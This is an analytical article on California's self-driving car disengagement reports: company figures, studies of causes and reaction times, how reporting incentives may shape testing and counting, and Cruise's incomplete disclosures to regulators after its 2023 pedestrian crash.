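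A system can initiate no disengagements because it is bad at recognizing trouble. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a research van running open-source driving software over 236 km of public roads. People initiated all 30 disengagements, because the software could not detect when it was operating outside its limits. In two of them, the link between the software and the van failed during steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

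Waymo's filing is unusually useful because it separates the two types. The table shows disengagements per 1,000 miles.

| Type of disengagement | To November 2015 | To November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected a failure | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Safe operation required the driver to take control | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All reportable disengagements | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the improvement came from a drop in failures that the software detected. The main triggers were a broken connection between the primary and backup systems, strange readings from position or acceleration sensors, and problems in monitoring the steering and brakes. The drop is therefore reasonable evidence that components became more reliable, but little evidence of how well the cars understood traffic. A less sensitive alarm would also have lowered the figure, although Waymo said it set its thresholds conservatively. The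 rate of disengagements begun by drivers fell by 19%, which could easily be chance because there were only about 70 to 80 in each period.

Even the first row shows only part of the software's threshold for handing over control. Waymo's software also did so in many situations that involved no failure and needed no immediate response, and the company did not have to report those.

### The figures from 2014 to 2025

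In the first reporting period, from September 2014 to November 2015, test cars drove 460,097 miles in autonomous mode, and Google's cars drove 92% of those miles (Dixit, Chand and Nair, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). The yearly total passed 2 million miles in 2018 (CollisionWeek, *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles*, 2019) and reached 9,068,861 in 2023 (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024).

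Test mileage then halved to 4,498,066 in the year after Cruise lost its driverless permits. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* reports that 3,945,171 of those miles were driven with a safety driver. The other 12% had nobody at the wheel to intervene, so including them makes the statewide disengagement rate look lower. The total was again more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, the last full year.

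The table gives counts for individual companies. The Bosch and BMW figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment*. Uber's come from a later Consumer Watchdog release, and Consumer Watchdog also published Nuro's. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* gives Waymo's count for 2019, and Fortune (2021) gives Apple's for 2019 and 2020.

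| Company and reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 0.80 |
| Waymo (formerly Google), 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.20 |
| BMW, 2016 | 638 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Bosch, 2016 | 981 | 1,442 | 1,470 |
| Apple, 2018 | 79,745 | 69,510 | 872 |
| Uber, 2018 | 26,899 | 70,165 | 2,608 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 0.08 |
| Apple, 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 |
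| Apple, 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 6.9 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 0.49 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 1.5 |

A few companies can dominate the total. In 2016 Bosch drove about 0.15% of the test miles and reported 56% of the disengagements.

Accounts of Apple's 2018 disengagement count differ by a factor of ten. techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of a news article from the time, gives 6,951, while MacDailyNews' *California DMV data shows Apple ranks dead last in autonomous vehicle disengagements* (2019) gives 69,510. The smaller number is almost certainly a mistake, because the same article gives Apple's rate as one disengagement every 1.15 miles, which fits 69,510. The rate reported by 9to5Mac, 871.65 per 1,000 miles, also fits the larger number.

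A study based on the department's files also supports the larger number. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) started with 159,840 disengagements up to November 2018, about 147,000 of them from two companies, probably Apple and Uber. If Apple had reported only 6,951 in 2018, the two companies' counts for that year would fall about 70,000 short of the 147,000.

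Much of the apparent hundredfold improvement in Apple's disengagement rate over one year may come from a change in counting. Apple revised its reporting threshold during 2018. Under the new threshold, its cars had one important disengagement every 2,005 miles, compared with one every 1.1 miles in the full data, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

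### What researchers found about causes

Boggs and colleagues discarded the 147,000 disengagements from the two companies that reported the most, because the descriptions hardly varied. Every disengagement started by a person was described only as "operator takeover". After other exclusions, such as planned tests and unclear causes, they had 5,731 left, less than 4% of the original number. People had started 75% of these. As Khan and colleagues summarize the results, planning problems caused 35%, software and hardware problems 26%, perception problems 21%, the environment or other road users 12%, and control problems 7%.

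In Khan and colleagues' own analysis of the 2022 and 2023 reports, the largest category was prediction, at about 24%, in which the software misjudged what another road user would do. But the shares changed greatly between the two years. Planning fell from 30% to 9% of reports, and hardware, software and other system problems rose from 11% to 24%. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the breakdown partly depends on how much one company tested and how it worded its reports.

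The wording of the disengagement descriptions was often of little use. Only 238 of the 8,216 in 2022 were distinct, and only 304 of the 6,562 in 2023, nearly half of them from Bosch. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, had already found several shortcomings in the rules when they analyzed triggers and the average mileage before a failure.

A study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, also summarized by Khan and colleagues, attributed 69% to the limits of a working system, such as a missed object or a badly predicted path, and only 14% to faults. Checks for broken components would miss most of these problems, as they would have missed the problem in the Cruise crash. In another 8%, the system correctly handed over control on its own without creating a hazard. A safety score based on the raw count would penalize those handovers too.

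### Reaction times and crashes

The early reports also recorded how quickly test drivers took control after an alert. Dixit and colleagues found an average of 0.83 seconds in 165 cases at Google and 0.84 seconds in 487 cases at Mercedes-Benz. Waymo's average for 2016 was 0.90 seconds. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which reviews this research, reports averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds across three studies, including one by Banerjee and colleagues in 2018.

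These times are about half of the 1.62 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' model gives for a typical Level 2 takeover. Test drivers are trained, alert and expecting trouble, so their times are a poor guide to the notice an ordinary owner needs. The measured time also ends when the driver takes control, before any maneuver is complete. Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation of 0.90 seconds was larger than its average, which suggests some responses were much slower than average.

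Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as companies accumulated miles, and suggested that drivers had come to trust the cars. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. This is weak evidence of a dangerous loss of alertness, though one is possible. Researchers could not follow the trend for long, because only the 2015 to 2017 reports include reaction times.

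The study also found that months with more system-initiated disengagements per mile had more driver-initiated ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Dixit and colleagues again attributed this to trust, reasoning that drivers take over sooner when the system disengages often. But immature software or a month of difficult roads could raise both rates without any change in trust.

The evidence on crashes is even weaker. Dixit and colleagues correlated crashes with miles driven, which does not show that companies with more disengagements crash more. They found a correlation of 0.98 between cumulative crashes and cumulative miles, but two totals that can only grow will nearly always rise together. Only ten crashes occurred in the reporting period, nine of them involving Google cars. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* describes 5,326 disengagement records up to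 January 2017 and notes that in most instances no crash resulted.

### Do fewer disengagements mean a safer system?

Anyone who ranks companies by disengagements per mile is assuming four things:

1. The companies count the same kinds of events.
2. Each disengagement marks a situation that the software would have handled badly.
3. Each situation that the software would handle badly leads to a disengagement.
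4. A mile of testing exposes every company's cars to the same hazards.

Apple's two rates for the same cars cast doubt on the first assumption. Khan and colleagues found that each company used its own definition of a disengagement. The choice of definition can change the rate even when a company doesn't intend to mislead. Of the 30 disengagements in Seegert and colleagues' study, 6 were cases in which the driver didn't need to intervene, and about 8 were cases in which the van had stopped safely but could not continue. Counting all 30 gives a rate of 205 per 1,000 miles, which falls to about 109 if both groups are left out.

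The second assumption is common in advocacy and research. Consumer Watchdog said that Waymo's technology "failed 124 times" in 2016. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses two years of reports to model how often disengagements recur. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as treating a disengagement as the vehicle's failure. This definition works for a statistical model, but many of these disengagements are precautions.

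Google replayed its drivers' interventions in a simulator to test which ones had mattered. Of the 69 disengagements that drivers initiated in the first reporting period, 13 would have ended in a collision. That is about one per 33,000 miles, compared with one reported disengagement of any kind per 1,244 miles. The other 56 were still relevant to safety, for example because the car might have failed to yield to a pedestrian. Google ran the simulations itself, and their accuracy depends on how well it modeled other road users.

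The third assumption has had less attention and may be the most dangerous. A driver can fail to take over because they miss a hazard or trust the software to deal with it. If the software does not hand over control either, there is no disengagement to report.

Suppose two fleets each meet one hazard per 1,000 miles that the software would handle badly. Fleet A's drivers step in at half of these hazards and at no other time. Fleet B's drivers step in at every hazard and, as a precaution, four more times per 1,000 miles.

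| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazards at which the driver steps in | 500 | 1,000 |
| Precautionary interventions | 0 | 4,000 |
| Hazards left unaddressed | 500 | 0 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.5 | 5 |

Fleet A's rate is ten times lower, although its software is no better and its testing is more dangerous. Even if both companies replayed their interventions in a simulator and removed every needless one, Fleet A would still report the lower rate, 0.5 per 1,000 miles against Fleet B's 1. A replay starts from an intervention, so it cannot find a hazard at which nobody intervened. To find those hazards, Fleet A's company would have to review driving in which autonomous mode stayed on. A random sample of 10,000 miles would contain about five of them.

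The example shows only that the ranking can be wrong. If drivers in both fleets were equally alert and cautious, the fleet with fewer hazards would also have the lower rate. But the reports don't measure alertness or caution, so a reader cannot tell when that condition holds.

The fourth assumption fails because the reports give the road type for each disengagement but don't break down miles by road type. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this among the reasons for caution, along with changes in the technology and in the threshold for automatic disengagement. Disengagements on streets fell from 3,908 in 2022 to 1,580 in 2023. Without the number of miles driven on streets, readers can't tell whether the cars got better at city driving or did less of it.

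### Waymo's criticism and the general problem

Waymo used to present its disengagement rate as a sign of progress. In a post about its 2018 results, Waymo (2019) said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car performed, and reported that its rate had fallen to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles. A year later the rate had fallen again, but Waymo now said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from competitors, according to Claims Journal. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that judging companies by the rate could make test drivers hesitate to turn on autonomous mode.

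Waymo's result was excellent, so its criticism shouldn't be dismissed as a reaction to a bad one. But Jim McPherson, an automated-vehicle lawyer, told the same publication that some of the industry's objections seemed disingenuous, because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Both criticisms can be right. The rate is a poor way to compare companies, and the companies could have made the reports more useful by describing disengagements better.

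The department had always warned against such comparisons. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people make a general mistake when they read data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as a test of which system is better. Even accurate data may not support that conclusion. They describe four kinds of mismatch: the recorded event is not the capability of interest, the opportunities for that event differ, the conditions differ from those in the claim, or the way an organization collects the data affects the result.

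As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a statement of what someone must establish before using such data to compare systems. For example, a company might use disengagements to claim that its software mishandles fewer situations per 1,000 miles than last year's version on the same dry suburban streets. To support that claim, it would need to judge every intervention by the same method in both years and search a sample of uninterrupted driving for missed hazards. The paper presents an argument without new measurements, so it does not show how often rankings by disengagement rate are wrong. It also points out that a contract cannot solve the problem that the company usually has the best data and an interest in the result.

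### The best case for the reports

The strongest reason to use disengagements is that serious crashes are too rare to provide enough data in a reasonable time. Lin and colleagues, citing Kalra and Paddock (2016), report that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Dixit and colleagues cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles in California. By a rough calculation, a company would need to drive about 324 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet's rate is lower. At 9 million miles a year, all the test cars in California together would need 36 years to drive that far.

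Disengagements accumulate far faster than crashes. A company with one disengagement per 1,000 miles has about 100 after 100,000 miles, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. This advantage matters most for newcomers. Waymo's analysis of its injury crashes covers more than 270 million driverless miles, so researchers can now answer many questions about the company from crash records instead of using disengagements as a substitute.

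Trends within one company are also more informative than comparisons between companies, provided that the company keeps the same definition of a disengagement, gives its drivers the same instructions and tests on the same kinds of road. Nuro's disengagement rate tripled between 2024 and 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it reported 244, so chance cannot explain the increase. Consumer Watchdog took the increase as a bad sign for the robotaxi service that Nuro, Uber and Lucid planned to start in San Francisco. It may be right, but new vehicles, busier streets or more cautious test drivers could also have caused the increase, so the trend is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed.

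The causes of disengagements can be more useful than the count, because an engineer can work on each one. In Seegert and colleagues' test, the van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. In three of the other four cases, the software misread a red light and the driver had to prevent a violation, which is a serious problem over only 236 km. In eight more cases, the software lost track of an object that was still there, once a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it.

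Seegert and colleagues could identify them because they had the van's logs and sensor data, and an expert reviewed the scene leading up to each disengagement. They also graded severity on a five-level scale, from an unnecessary intervention to one that prevented a likely accident. The grades are partly subjective, and the test covered only four days on one route. But readers can learn from the 30 cases which errors were dangerous and which interventions were unnecessary, which they can't learn from thousands of reports that list only "operator takeover".

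## How reporting can change what is recorded and how vehicles are driven

A company that expects outsiders to judge it by its published disengagement rate can lower that rate without improving its software. It can test on easier roads, intervene less often or later, or leave more interventions out of its report. Of these, only intervening less often or later directly makes the roads more dangerous.

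| Response to the count | Example | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driving easier routes | Moving tests from a city center to a suburb | Less danger during tests, but less practice on hard streets |
| Intervening less or later | Waiting to see whether the car will brake for a cyclist | More danger on the road at once |
| Counting fewer interventions | Classing a takeover as routine | No direct effect on the road, but problems stay hidden |

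Company filings and official findings document some of these responses, while rivals and former insiders only allege others. Some are merely plausible, because the incentive exists but nobody has shown that a company acted on it.

### How a reported handover raises the threshold

In the earlier comparison of continuing with yielding, a crash cost 1 and a handover with ten seconds' notice cost 0.0003. The system should therefore yield when its chance of crashing, p, is above 0.0003. Suppose that every handover the developer has to report also costs it an extra r, in lost reputation or a delayed permit. The developer now does best by yielding only when

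p > 0.0003 + r.

With r = 0.0005, the threshold rises from 0.0003 to 0.0008. If a crash costs $1 million, this r is equivalent to $500 per reported handover. The car then keeps control whenever its chance of crashing is between 0.0003 and 0.0008, even though handing over would be safer.

Suppose a million such cases are spread evenly across that range. Continuing would lead to about 550 crashes. Handing over would lead to 200 crashes, plus inconvenience to drivers equivalent to another 100, so it is better overall, with total harm equivalent to 300 crashes. But handing over would also damage the developer's reputation, a loss equivalent to 500 crashes. This raises the developer's own total for handing over to 800, so it prefers to continue.

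The same reasoning applies to a test driver deciding whether to take over, if the driver's employer cares about the number of disengagements. In either case, the car may be able to slow down instead. Slowing down does not count as a disengagement, so a careful developer can reduce the danger without adding to its total.

Counting reported handovers can also encourage waiting. In the earlier example of a fog bank with a 10% chance of being too thick, asking the driver to take over at once had an expected loss of 0.0003, and waiting had one of about 0.002. Asking at once always produces a reported handover, while waiting produces one only 10% of the time. Waiting therefore becomes the better choice for the developer when r is above about 0.0019, nearly four times the value in the first example. On these numbers, a modest r discourages borderline handovers, but r must be much larger before the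 developer benefits from handing over late.

### Do real companies face this incentive?

The model is based on the assumptions that the count matters to the company, that the company can influence its drivers or its software, and that its losses from crashes are too small to cancel the incentive.

Companies advertised favorable disengagement rates. Waymo announced in 2019 that its disengagement rate had halved in a year. According to The Robot Report, Cruise publicized an average of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020, although Kyle Vogt, its chief technology officer, had dismissed the metric as a guide to readiness a year earlier.

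However, Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016) quotes Google's first report to the state, in which the company said its objective was to gather as much data as possible while operating safely, not to minimize disengagements. Waymo repeated this in a filing a year later, where it also highlighted a 75% fall in its disengagement rate. A company's stated aims are weak evidence of what it does, but Google had a good engineering reason to want disengagements, since each one could reveal a fault to fix.

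California gave companies little official reason to worry about a high rate. The California State Assembly summary of the 2018 permit rules lists no maximum, and a spokesman for the motor vehicle department told Claims Journal that the department did not intend the reports for comparing companies. Any harm to a company from a high rate probably came mainly from investors, business partners and the press.

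A company's instructions can affect how often its drivers intervene. Apple required test drivers to take control whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt about safety. A company could instead discourage intervention by giving the opposite instruction or by praising drivers with few interventions.

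However, a test driver may be hurt in a crash, so an annual statistic is unlikely to matter much to one who sees a truck closing fast. The incentive should be stronger in mild cases, where the driver sees little danger, and in the software's own thresholds, which engineers set at their desks. Chris Urmson worried that pressure on drivers would affect whether they turned autonomous mode on at all. A driver who leaves it off at a difficult junction makes the test easier but does not put anyone at risk.

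The most serious objection to the model is that it may understate what a crash costs the developer. Fenwick (2020), a law firm, notes that even one crash with substantial damage or injury could have major consequences for a company and perhaps for the whole industry. In the example with r = 0.0005, a crash would have to cost the developer six times as much as the model assumes to bring the threshold back to 0.0003. A company that expects a serious crash to close it down may well face a cost that high. But most crashes are minor, and other people bear part of the harm. If the developer bears only half the cost of a crash, its threshold rises to 0.0014.

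No study has measured whether the reporting duty made test drivers or software intervene less or later, so this effect is plausible but unproven. Waymo's rate of driver-initiated disengagements fell 19% between its first two reports. This is consistent with growing reluctance to intervene, but better software or chance could also explain it.

### Testing on easier roads

Vogt made the best-known version of this accusation in January 2020, in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Vogt wrote that companies chose their demonstration routes carefully, avoided areas with many cyclists and pedestrians, restricted where passengers could get in and out, and limited the maneuvers their cars would attempt, all "in order to limit the number of disengagements."

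Changing where cars drive can have a large effect on their disengagement rate. Suppose a company's cars disengage 1.8 times per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.2 times in the suburbs. If they drive half their miles in each, the overall rate is 1.0. If the company cuts the city's share to 20%, the rate falls to 0.52, even though the software has not changed.

Vogt's claim is believable, but it remains an allegation. He named no companies and gave no figures in the quoted passage, which is about demonstration rides, and these may be a small part of a company's mileage. Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco, so it stood to gain if readers discounted the low rates of companies that tested in easier places. Fenwick's article reports that others in the industry accused competitors of making their miles easier over time to appear to be making progress, but it doesn't name them either.

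Cruise's record shows that a company could advertise a falling disengagement rate while testing on hard streets. In its report for 2018, quoted in *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019), the company said it sought out the hardest situations. It drove almost all of its 447,621 miles on San Francisco streets, and its rate improved from one disengagement per 1,236 miles to one per 5,205. This is some evidence against the idea that companies generally moved their testing to easier roads, although the description of the routes is Cruise's own and the company did not publish a measure of their difficulty.

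Companies could also test where it would not be counted. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida became testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure. In 2019 Aurora drove 39,729 test miles, mostly on public roads, but only 13,429 of them in autonomous mode. It also ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Simulated miles and miles driven by a person cannot add disengagements to the report.

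Aurora had good reasons to use simulation, which can repeat a rare situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Arizona also offers dry weather and wide roads. Fenwick argues that the reports instead pushed companies toward road driving, because those with few road miles looked unprepared even if they had learned a lot in simulation. A company that cared about how it looked therefore had reason to drive many easy miles.

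Testing on easier roads probably makes the roads safer during the tests, but it can create danger later if a company uses a low rate from suburban streets to justify a service in a crowded city.

### Deciding which interventions count

The best-documented effect of reporting is on how companies count disengagements, because they have described their methods in writing. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* (early 2018) found that Nvidia included disengagements that happened at the start or end of a drive, while Nissan left them out.

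Google sorted its disengagements using the simulator replays described earlier. The replays indicated that 13 of the 69 driver takeovers in its first report would have ended in a crash if the driver had not intervened. Google said its cars drove more than 230,000 miles from April to November 2015 without another such takeover. Engineers could also simulate thousands of variations on each event, with slightly different timing and speeds.

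Replaying events in this way has an advantage, because drivers can be as cautious as they like without hurting the company's rate if needless takeovers don't count. If only one precautionary takeover in 20 is reportable, the average penalty for taking over falls from 0.0005 to 0.000025, and the threshold is 0.000325, almost back at the right level.

The drawback is that the company's engineers gain more control over the count. Waymo reported 124 of the many thousands of disengagements its cars had in the year to November 2016. If the total was 5,000, reclassifying one in 100 of the unreported ones as reportable would have added about 49 to the count, an increase of about 40%. Waymo said in its filing that replays helped to identify events with safety significance, but didn't explain exactly how the replays affected the decision to report. There is no evidence that Waymo misused this discretion.

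The rule left room for interpretation about which takeovers to report. In November 2017, the driver of a Cruise test car named Pickle took control when a traffic light turned red while the car was in a crosswalk, and drove on to avoid blocking it. Cruise's report listed four disengagements that month, but not this one. The company told Jalopnik that immediate safety did not require the takeover and that nothing had failed. Jalopnik thought the event should have counted. Cruise's reading fits the wording of the rule, but it leaves readers of the report unaware that the software was stopping the car in a crosswalk.

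A more serious allegation concerns Cruise, which reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. A person involved in the testing said that one car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. If several dozen means about 40, that is about one every nine miles, compared with about one every 380 miles in the report. The source was anonymous and no records support the claim, so it does not establish that Cruise broke the rule.

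Apple described the largest change in a December 2018 letter to the California DMV. Before July 2018, it counted every takeover and every software disengagement. From July, it reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

| Period | Miles | Reported disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 3,112 |
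| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 0.5 |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000. Improvements to the cars may explain a little of this, but the new definition must explain most of it. Apple disclosed the change and described its earlier count as over-inclusive, so the letter is evidence of a different definition, not of concealment. Apple also attached a fuller account of its methods, but the department did not publish it with the letter.

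The new definition may have been narrower than the state's rule, which covered any disengagement caused by a detected failure, whether or not it might have led to an accident. The earlier disengagements included 36,359 that came from problems the software detected in its own inputs, outputs or decisions. At least some of these seem to be failures under the rule.

Apple's motive is unclear. In 2017 it had criticized the reporting requirement for failing to give the public transparent and intuitive safety data, according to 9to5Mac. Apple changed its method before its first report, in 2018, so no embarrassing number had yet been published, though it could have foreseen one. Its 2019 rate was about 8.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles, about 17 times its 2018 rate after the change. An outsider cannot tell whether Apple had changed its definition again, chosen harder roads or installed worse software.

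California sometimes enforced its reporting requirements. In 2018 Consumer Watchdog reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had required companies to explain vague terms. Waymo then clarified that a "perception discrepancy" meant that part of the car's perception system had failed to detect an object correctly. The state also suspended Kaizr's license for failing to file a report despite testing on public roads, according to The Robot Report. The department could easily notice a missing report, but it would have needed a company's logs to find a disengagement that the company hadn't reported.

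### Systems that never enter the count

If a reporting rule excludes a whole system, the company doesn't have to omit individual events to keep them out of its report. California's disengagement reports did not cover Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so they did not include takeovers by its customers on California streets.

Tesla held a testing permit, but it reported no autonomous miles for 2017 or 2018. For 2019, it reported a single 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. Meanwhile, it used data from customers' cars around the world to develop its software.

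Suppose two cars drive the same route through San Francisco, and the person in each takes over once to avoid a cyclist. One car is a Level 4 prototype with a test driver, and the other is a customer's Level 2 car. The company testing the prototype may have to report the takeover, but nobody has to report the customer's, even though the danger was the same and the customer has less training.

The documented exclusion left the state with no official count of takeovers for a system that many more people used than any test fleet. It is not evidence that Tesla chose Level 2 to avoid reporting. The company says that drivers must supervise the system constantly, which is consistent with Level 2. The classification also has other advantages for Tesla, such as letting it sell the system without a testing or deployment permit.

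### What Cruise told officials after the 2023 crash

A report can also include an event but leave out its most important part. This happened after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, stopped, and then moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise told or gave officials |
|---|---|
| October 3 | Sends NHTSA the full video, but leaves the dragging out of its written report |
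| October 3 | Tells the state utilities commission by phone that the car stopped immediately on impact |
| October 11 | Leaves the dragging out of its ten-day report to NHTSA |
| October 13 | Uploads the full video for the California DMV |
| October 19 | Gives the utilities commission the full video |
| November 3 | Describes the dragging in a report to NHTSA for the first time |

An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, commissioned by Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on October 3. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing all of it clearly. California DMV officials believed they had seen only footage ending at the car's first stop, but the law firm concluded that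 Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video.

Two people who attended the DMV meeting recalled a Cruise employee saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". That phrase covers the car's second movement, but an official would not learn from it that a person was trapped under the car at the time.

The investigation gives direct evidence that concern for reputation can affect disclosure. Early news stories blamed Cruise for the first collision, which a human driver had caused. Cruise's leaders fixated on correcting this and left out other important facts. Some employees later said they had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead.

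Cruise admitted to more than that in November 2024, when it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The law firm had not interviewed any regulators and was working for the companies it was examining. The admission therefore deserves more weight on the question of intent, even though companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial.

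Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission's penalty was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that leaving out essential facts can be enough to break its rules, so the commission did not have to prove intent. The ruling also called it misleading for Cruise to claim publicly that it had shared information "proactively".

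The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing its driverless permits probably cost Cruise far more, since it never regained them and General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi business. Companies now have a clear example of what a misleading report can cost, but Cruise was caught partly because a video existed and several agencies compared what they had seen. A company might expect to get away with leaving something out of a report on a minor crash at night with no witnesses.

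Cruise also reviewed its earlier federal crash reports and added necessary details about its driving system or the incident to four of them, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The consent order then required the company to report, every 90 days, the number of vehicles and miles in each zip code and whether a safety driver was on board. With those figures, NHTSA could compare the number of incidents with the amount of driving, which it could not do from crash narratives alone.

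### Tesla's data labels and withheld narratives

NHTSA has a different concern about Tesla. The labeling limits mentioned earlier prevented the company from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes "could have led to under-reporting" for part of the period. The agency has not said that Tesla deliberately left anything out.

Tesla itself described the labeling limits, but under-reporting is only a possibility, and NHTSA has not estimated how many crashes might be missing. The labeling problem may have had nothing to do with incentives. Still, a company has less reason to spend money on better labels if the main result will be a higher crash count.

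A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the written description of a crash from the public as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. The agency still receives the description, so the redaction does not mislead the regulator as Cruise's reports did. But an outside researcher may learn that a car using driver assistance hit a parked vehicle without learning whether the car warned the driver or who was braking. Without those details, the researcher cannot tell a late handover from a missed danger.

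Some narratives may contain trade secrets, such as how a sensor works. The times of a warning and of the driver's takeover are much harder to defend as secrets, and NHTSA could publish them separately. There is no public evidence that redaction has changed how Tesla's cars drive.

### When better detection makes a company look worse

A careful company can also have a higher count because it detects more problems. Waymo's cars ran thousands of self-checks every second and handed over control for problems as small as a broken wire between the main and backup systems. Without that check, a car would keep driving and its company would have no handover to report. Apple's broad definition also raised its count. News coverage suggested that its cars might be the worst performers in California, while companies with narrower definitions looked far better.

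Crash counts have the same weakness, because a company can't report a crash it never learns of, and the federal reporting deadline starts only when the company receives notice. A robotaxi operator can usually learn of a crash from cameras, a remote connection or a passenger's complaint. But Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

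Suppose two companies' fleets each have 1,000 crashes over the same distance. One company learns of all 1,000 from its telemetry, the data its cars send back automatically. The other learns only of the 180 in which an airbag deployed. The second company would appear more than five times as safe. In practice, police reports, lawsuits and news stories would reveal some of the missing crashes, so the gap in recorded crashes would be smaller. No study has measured this gap between actual companies.

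This discourages companies from improving their telemetry. If the second company upgrades its cars to detect every crash, its reported crash rate will rise more than fivefold even though its cars are no less safe. Comparing only crashes that every company is likely to detect, such as those with airbag deployments, avoids most of this problem but leaves out minor crashes.

### How researchers could measure the effect

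No study has measured how much California's reporting requirement changed where companies tested, when their drivers intervened or which interventions they counted. The state's decision to end disengagement reports in April 2026 provides a chance to find out, because some companies tested in both California and Arizona before and after the change.

Suppose a company's internal logs show that drivers in California took over at their own discretion 8 times per 1,000 miles before the state's reports ended in April 2026 and 10 times afterward. In Arizona, which had no such reports, the rate rose from 8 to 9 over the same period. The rise in Arizona probably reflects new software or new instructions, so the remaining increase of 1 per 1,000 miles in California might result from ending the reports. For this comparison to be valid, the company would have to define discretionary takeovers the same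 way throughout and use data from similar roads.

More takeovers would not necessarily mean safer driving, because the extra ones could be needless. Researchers could also measure the time to collision when each driver took over. If the reports had made drivers wait longer to take over, that time should have lengthened in California once the reports ended.

California replaced the reports with other reporting requirements, which complicates the comparison. Companies must still report takeovers that follow a system failure, and testing companies must report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The cleanest test would therefore use discretionary takeovers on roads with lower limits, where companies no longer have to report those takeovers and the new braking rule doesn't apply.

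If drivers take over once per 1,000 miles, such a study would need about 350,000 miles under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in that rate. Including routine takeovers, which are far more common, would considerably reduce the distance needed.

Changes in routes would show up in location data, for instance as a lower share of miles on busy streets in California than in Arizona. To check whether companies report the right number of disengagements, a regulator could draw a random sample of all logged disengagements and have reviewers classify them without knowing which company they came from. If a company had reported 124 of its 5,000 logged disengagements, but the reviewers judged 5% of its sampled disengagements reportable, it should have reported about 250.

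Researchers could also test the effect on drivers safely by putting trained test drivers in a simulator and telling a random half that their employer will publish their number of takeovers. If that half took over later than the others in the same situations, being told about publication would be the cause. People may take more risks in a simulator than on a road, so the size of the effect would be uncertain, but the experiment would show whether publishing the count can delay takeovers at all.

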